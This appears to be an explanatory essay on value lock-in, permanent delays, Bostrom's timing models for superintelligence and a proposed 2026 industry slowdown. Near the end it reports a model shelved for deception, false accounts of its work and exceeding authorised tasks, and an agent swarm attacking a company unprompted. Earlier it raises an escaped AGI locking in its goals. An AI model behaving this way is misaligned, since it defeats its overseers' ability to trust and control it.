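MacAskill says an effect avoids the objection only if it could easily not have happened, lasts for a meaningful share of civilisation's lifetime, and changes how good we should expect the distant future to be.

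Most of the early steps in the history of technology fail at least one of these conditions. Agriculture would probably have developed anyway. The head start that war gave some French regions depended on chance, but their lead in industry faded within a century. Stephenson's track width might last as long as railways do, but it would make little difference to how good the future is.

Many people would call an effect that meets all three conditions lock-in, but the term is hard to define. If it means a state that nobody can leave, it excludes the case of a dictator who could change the laws but never does. MacAskill prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which lock-in occurs when far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. This definition also fits Arthur's competing technologies. Values become locked in worldwide when all powerful actors hold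 values from a much smaller range than before and are very unlikely to adopt any others.

Under this definition, a locked-in society can still change. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its government might look very different in a thousand years, but which country had won could still affect everything that followed.

### How values could stop changing

Past rulers died, couldn't choose the values of the next generation, and couldn't build institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes. MacAskill thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do almost any intellectual work people do, might remove all three limits. One objection is that nothing has been permanent so far, since empires have fallen and religions have split however hard their leaders tried to prevent it. MacAskill replies that past upheaval doesn't rule out later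 permanence, just as a roulette ball is unpredictable until it settles.

Suppose a dominant government wants its constitution to last for ever. It trains an AGI to enforce the constitution and makes every military and police robot obey the AGI. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so no single disaster can destroy them all. The working copies may change as they learn, so the government regularly loads the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant. Two countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way.

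People might also make their own values permanent. A believer could edit his mind so that no evidence would shake his faith. He could also give himself a desire to obey a particular teacher, along with a desire to keep that desire, and would then not want to undo the change. This would matter most if such people also held power and no longer aged.

A delay could also become permanent if parents or governments chose the next generation's values. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend partly on young people not inheriting all their elders' views. If people in 1700 had been able to choose their descendants' values, many would have made sure their descendants accepted slavery.

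Other developments would remove threats that have destabilised past regimes. A society that had already discovered nearly everything would face no disruptive inventions, and a world government would have no foreign rivals. Even without a world government, borders could become permanent if territory became much easier to defend than to attack, which might be the case in conflicts between star systems.

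### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime doesn't need all these tools at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure power for only ten years. They use that time to secure another twenty years, and those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has the technology to rule for ever.

Whether a regime could make a delay permanent depends on how quickly the regime becomes safer. Suppose it has a 10% chance of being overthrown each term. If every term lasts ten years, it has about a 17% chance of surviving seventeen terms, or 170 years. If each term is twice as long as the last, the chance is the same, but seventeen terms cover more than 1.3 million years. If the risk of overthrow also halves each term, the regime has about an 81% chance of surviving indefinitely. Past dictators have survived the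 first few terms at most.

### How much could this century settle?

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of the fall to events other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances. The variance falls by a third if events this century move the odds to about 79 to 21, in either direction. It also falls by a third, on average, if this century has a one-in-three chance of settling the outcome completely and otherwise changes nothing. The estimate is therefore compatible with either a large shift in the odds or a one-in-three chance of total lock-in.

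Any estimate of the chance of lock-in is a personal judgement, and critics can question each part of it. Forecasters on Metaculus, which MacAskill cites as a rough guide, put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 90%. Suppose lock-in requires AGI, then explosive technological progress, then a group that entrenches itself. If each of the last two has a 60% chance once the previous condition is met, the chance of lock-in is about 32%. If each has a 30% chance, it is about 8%. We can't tell which figure is closer to the truth from a list of plausible mechanisms.

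The technology may also not work well enough to make a delay permanent. An AGI that enforces a constitution for a million years has to keep following it throughout, and AI companies can't yet reliably keep a model within the limits of one task. But this is only partly reassuring, because an AGI that escaped its makers' control might lock in its own goals.

Predictability is the hardest condition to meet. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may turn out to have shaped the distant future, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and builds its liberal values into AI-enforced institutions. The founders couldn't have foreseen this. Their constitution also protected slavery, so an institution that enforced the original text for ever would have made the future much worse.

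### When a skipped improvement stays skipped

The abolition of slavery in the United States also shows how lock-in could turn a delay into a permanent loss. Abolition came late, but it was still possible because the constitution could be amended. If lock-in had happened first, slavery would never have been abolished.

Suppose there is a one-in-three chance of complete lock-in between now and 2100, spread evenly over the years. A ten-year delay in adopting a moral reform then has about a 5% chance of becoming permanent. If the whole risk instead falls within twenty years around the arrival of AGI, a ten-year delay in that period has an 18% chance of becoming permanent.

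These figures apply only to improvements that lock-in would prevent. A regime that fixed its values permanently could still adopt a better battery, and would probably want to. A delay in improving values or institutions is therefore more dangerous than a delay in improving most technologies.

A delay can also become permanent if the opportunity disappears in the meantime. If groups can claim star systems on a "finders keepers" basis and then defend them easily, a group that sets out late may find every nearby system taken, however capable it later becomes. MacAskill thinks this could happen surprisingly soon after AI starts to speed up research, because sending small probes across the galaxy would take only as much energy as the sun puts out in minutes or hours.

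A delay could become permanent if a rival decides the outcome first. MacAskill expects that if AI makes progress explosive, one country or alliance will become far more powerful than all the others and will probably try to protect that position.

A delay could also become permanent if civilisation collapses before anyone makes the improvement. This is most likely to matter when the improvement would itself have been a protection. A country that puts off building a vaccine factory loses a few years of readiness, and may lose far more if a pandemic comes during those years.

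### A second of delay against a percentage point of risk

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how much would be lost through delay if humanity could one day settle other stars. It considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and gives one estimate for minds running on computers and another for biological people.

| | Minds running on computers | Biological people |
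|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10^13 | 10^13 |
| People per star | 10^25 | 10^10 |
| People alive at once | 10^38 | 10^23 |
| Potential lives lost per second of delay | About 10^29 | More than 10^13 |

Even the lower figure is more than ten trillion lives a second. This seems to imply that people should develop technology as fast as they can, and that forgoing any step is a disaster.

Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years would lose only a tiny part of civilisation's possible future, while extinction would lose all of it. He calculates that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

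If settlement would last a billion years at a steady level, a one-year delay loses a billionth of the total. One percentage point of extinction risk loses a hundredth of the total in expectation, or 10 million years. A technology that brought settlement forward by a year but added a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would therefore lose a thousand times what it gained. If MacAskill is right that others would replace us three-quarters of the time, and their civilisation would be just as good, the 10 million years falls to 2.5 million, which makes no practical difference.

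The conclusion depends on adding up the value of lives, including those of people who may never exist, and on giving distant lives about as much weight as present ones. Bostrom notes that someone who cares mainly about people alive today should put more weight on speed, because those people may die before the benefits arrive.

### Waiting when people are dying

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that a superintelligence that goes well would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, raising the average to about 1,400 years. On those assumptions, launching one immediately would increase life expectancy, compared with never launching one, as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below about 97%.

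The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. In his basic model, people should launch once the risk of catastrophe has fallen to

P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The table gives the best delay for two starting levels of risk. Until that delay ends, each further year of waiting reduces the risk enough to make up for the deaths that year.

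| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

If risk falls by 10% a year, a 20% risk becomes 18% after one year. Waiting achieves little if safety improves very slowly, and a short wait is enough if it improves very quickly.

In Bostrom's basic model, a preference for benefits that come sooner usually lengthens the best delay. People who are old or ill have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. Bostrom also says that effective anti-ageing medicine from another source could justify waiting much longer, even if it were only expected soon. One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely this is, although it could overturn the result.

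The two papers can disagree about the same delay. Suppose waiting ten years would cut the risk from 10% to 9%. By the 2003 paper's reasoning, the wait loses ten years and gains the equivalent of about 10 million. In the 2026 paper's model, people alive today would live another 1,260 years on average with an immediate launch and about 1,000 with the wait, because more than a fifth of them would die during it. Their loss would be permanent, even though civilisation would recover from the delay. In an introduction to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he left out the perspective of reducing extinction risk and that it would affect which timing is best overall.

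### How a pause might never end

Bostrom suggests moving quickly until the system is finished, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers should learn fastest once they have it to study. A pause that comes too early may achieve little and make people unwilling to pause again.

He also warns that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. When the launch date arrives, people may decide to wait a little longer, and then do the same at each new date. This could happen even if nobody is inconsistent, because the decision may always rest with people healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. By the time those decades have passed, others with the same preference will have replaced them. The firm that kept putting off buying a press because a better one was always coming had the same problem.

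The risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on who controls it. If the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government ban can last longer. An international ban with strict enforcement is the most likely to become permanent, because nobody could continue the work. It could also preserve the conditions under which Bostrom's completion conjecture fails. But loose enforcement would leave development to the countries least willing to cooperate, so a longer pause isn't necessarily safer.

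### Declining a step that nobody could undo

Some of the steps in these arguments would themselves close off later improvements. Launching a superintelligence, adopting an AI-enforced constitution or making a first division of the stars would be hard to reverse. Putting off such a step has the same quasi-option value as the town's decision to wait before building a heating system, because later, better-informed people can still take it.

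Waiting works only if nobody else takes the step in the meantime. Suppose a government could lock in its present values, which would lead to a future worth 50. If it instead spends some decades on open debate, it will find better values that lead to a future worth 80, unless a rival first locks in worse values that lead to a future worth 20. If the chance of that is q, waiting is worth 80 − 60q on average, so the government should wait if q is below 50%.

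Each government would probably make this calculation by ranking its own values first. MacAskill observes that refusing to lock in one's values can look reckless to a liberal who fears fascism, and to a fascist who fears liberalism. If both act on that fear, each raises the other's estimate of q. An agreement that lowered q for everyone could make waiting the better choice for both, even if neither changed its view of what a good future is.

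Temporary measures need the same scrutiny. A government that takes emergency powers for ten years to stop a rival may sincerely intend to keep the future open, but those ten years could start lock-in escape velocity.

### The proposed slowdown of 2026

In September 2026, the head of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, proposed that the whole industry slow down somewhat (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Amodei's reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

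Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Amodei said he wasn't calling for a halt to training, but he thought "an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

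He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. His reasoning resembles Bostrom's case for pausing late.

Amodei did not estimate how much the extra time would improve safety, but Bostrom's basic model shows how much improvement would make a delay worthwhile for people alive today. If an immediate launch carried a 20% risk of killing everyone, a one-year delay would have to cut that risk to about 18%, and a two-year delay to about 16%. For someone who counts all future generations equally, a far smaller reduction would be enough.

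Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed a slower pace, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported the evaluators but said a handful of companies must not control the technology. Others, including the investor David Sacks, questioned Amodei's motives.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes the worst outcomes more likely. He objected to letting the industry police itself, and especially to letting Amodei set the pace when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's interests don't settle whether a slowdown would make people safer, but they matter to its design, because if every company slows down equally, the leader stays ahead.

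Governments were a bigger obstacle. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Both responses imply that a rival could make the delay permanent.

One company could hardly provide the extra year by itself. Bostrom estimates that the leading developer is only a few months ahead. A company with a three-month lead that stopped for a year would end up nine months behind a rival that carried on. The rival would reach the dangerous abilities only about three months later than the leader would have, so the world would gain only those three months.

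### A release that OpenAI skipped

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved model that it had already built and planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* (Digital Trends) reports that it was also better at writing and at handling complex jobs alone.

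OpenAI declined a release but kept the underlying model and hoped to build later ones on it. Its list of releases shows two smaller models, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026), a Romanian news report, says OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on one test of professional work, at a lower cost per task.

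Users therefore waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for a better Astra than OpenAI had planned. The company compared the new model with GPT-6 Astra, not the shelved one, so we can't tell from its figures whether users got every improvement they had missed. But none of the things that make a delay permanent had happened. OpenAI could still release a model in November, and no rival had shut it out of the market.

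Competitors did use the time to release new models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and three Gemini 4 models from Google between 10 and 18 November. Developers restricted some of the new abilities. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, mainly to organisations it had verified, and OpenAI added filters for certain security requests.

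A slowdown could have happened even though three companies released flagship models within ten days. Companies can release models they trained months earlier, and Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast. Measuring the pace would require knowing how quickly the companies' unreleased models were improving, which evaluators inside the companies could check.

Skipping one release was also fairly safe, since OpenAI could reverse the decision whenever it had a better model. It would be much harder for a company to stop using AI to build its next AI while its rivals continued. Amodei says that companies should pursue this self-improvement very carefully, "if at all". If it accelerates progress, a company that declines it alone could fall so far behind that its rivals decide what happens next. If every company declines it, they all progress more slowly but can still use it later.
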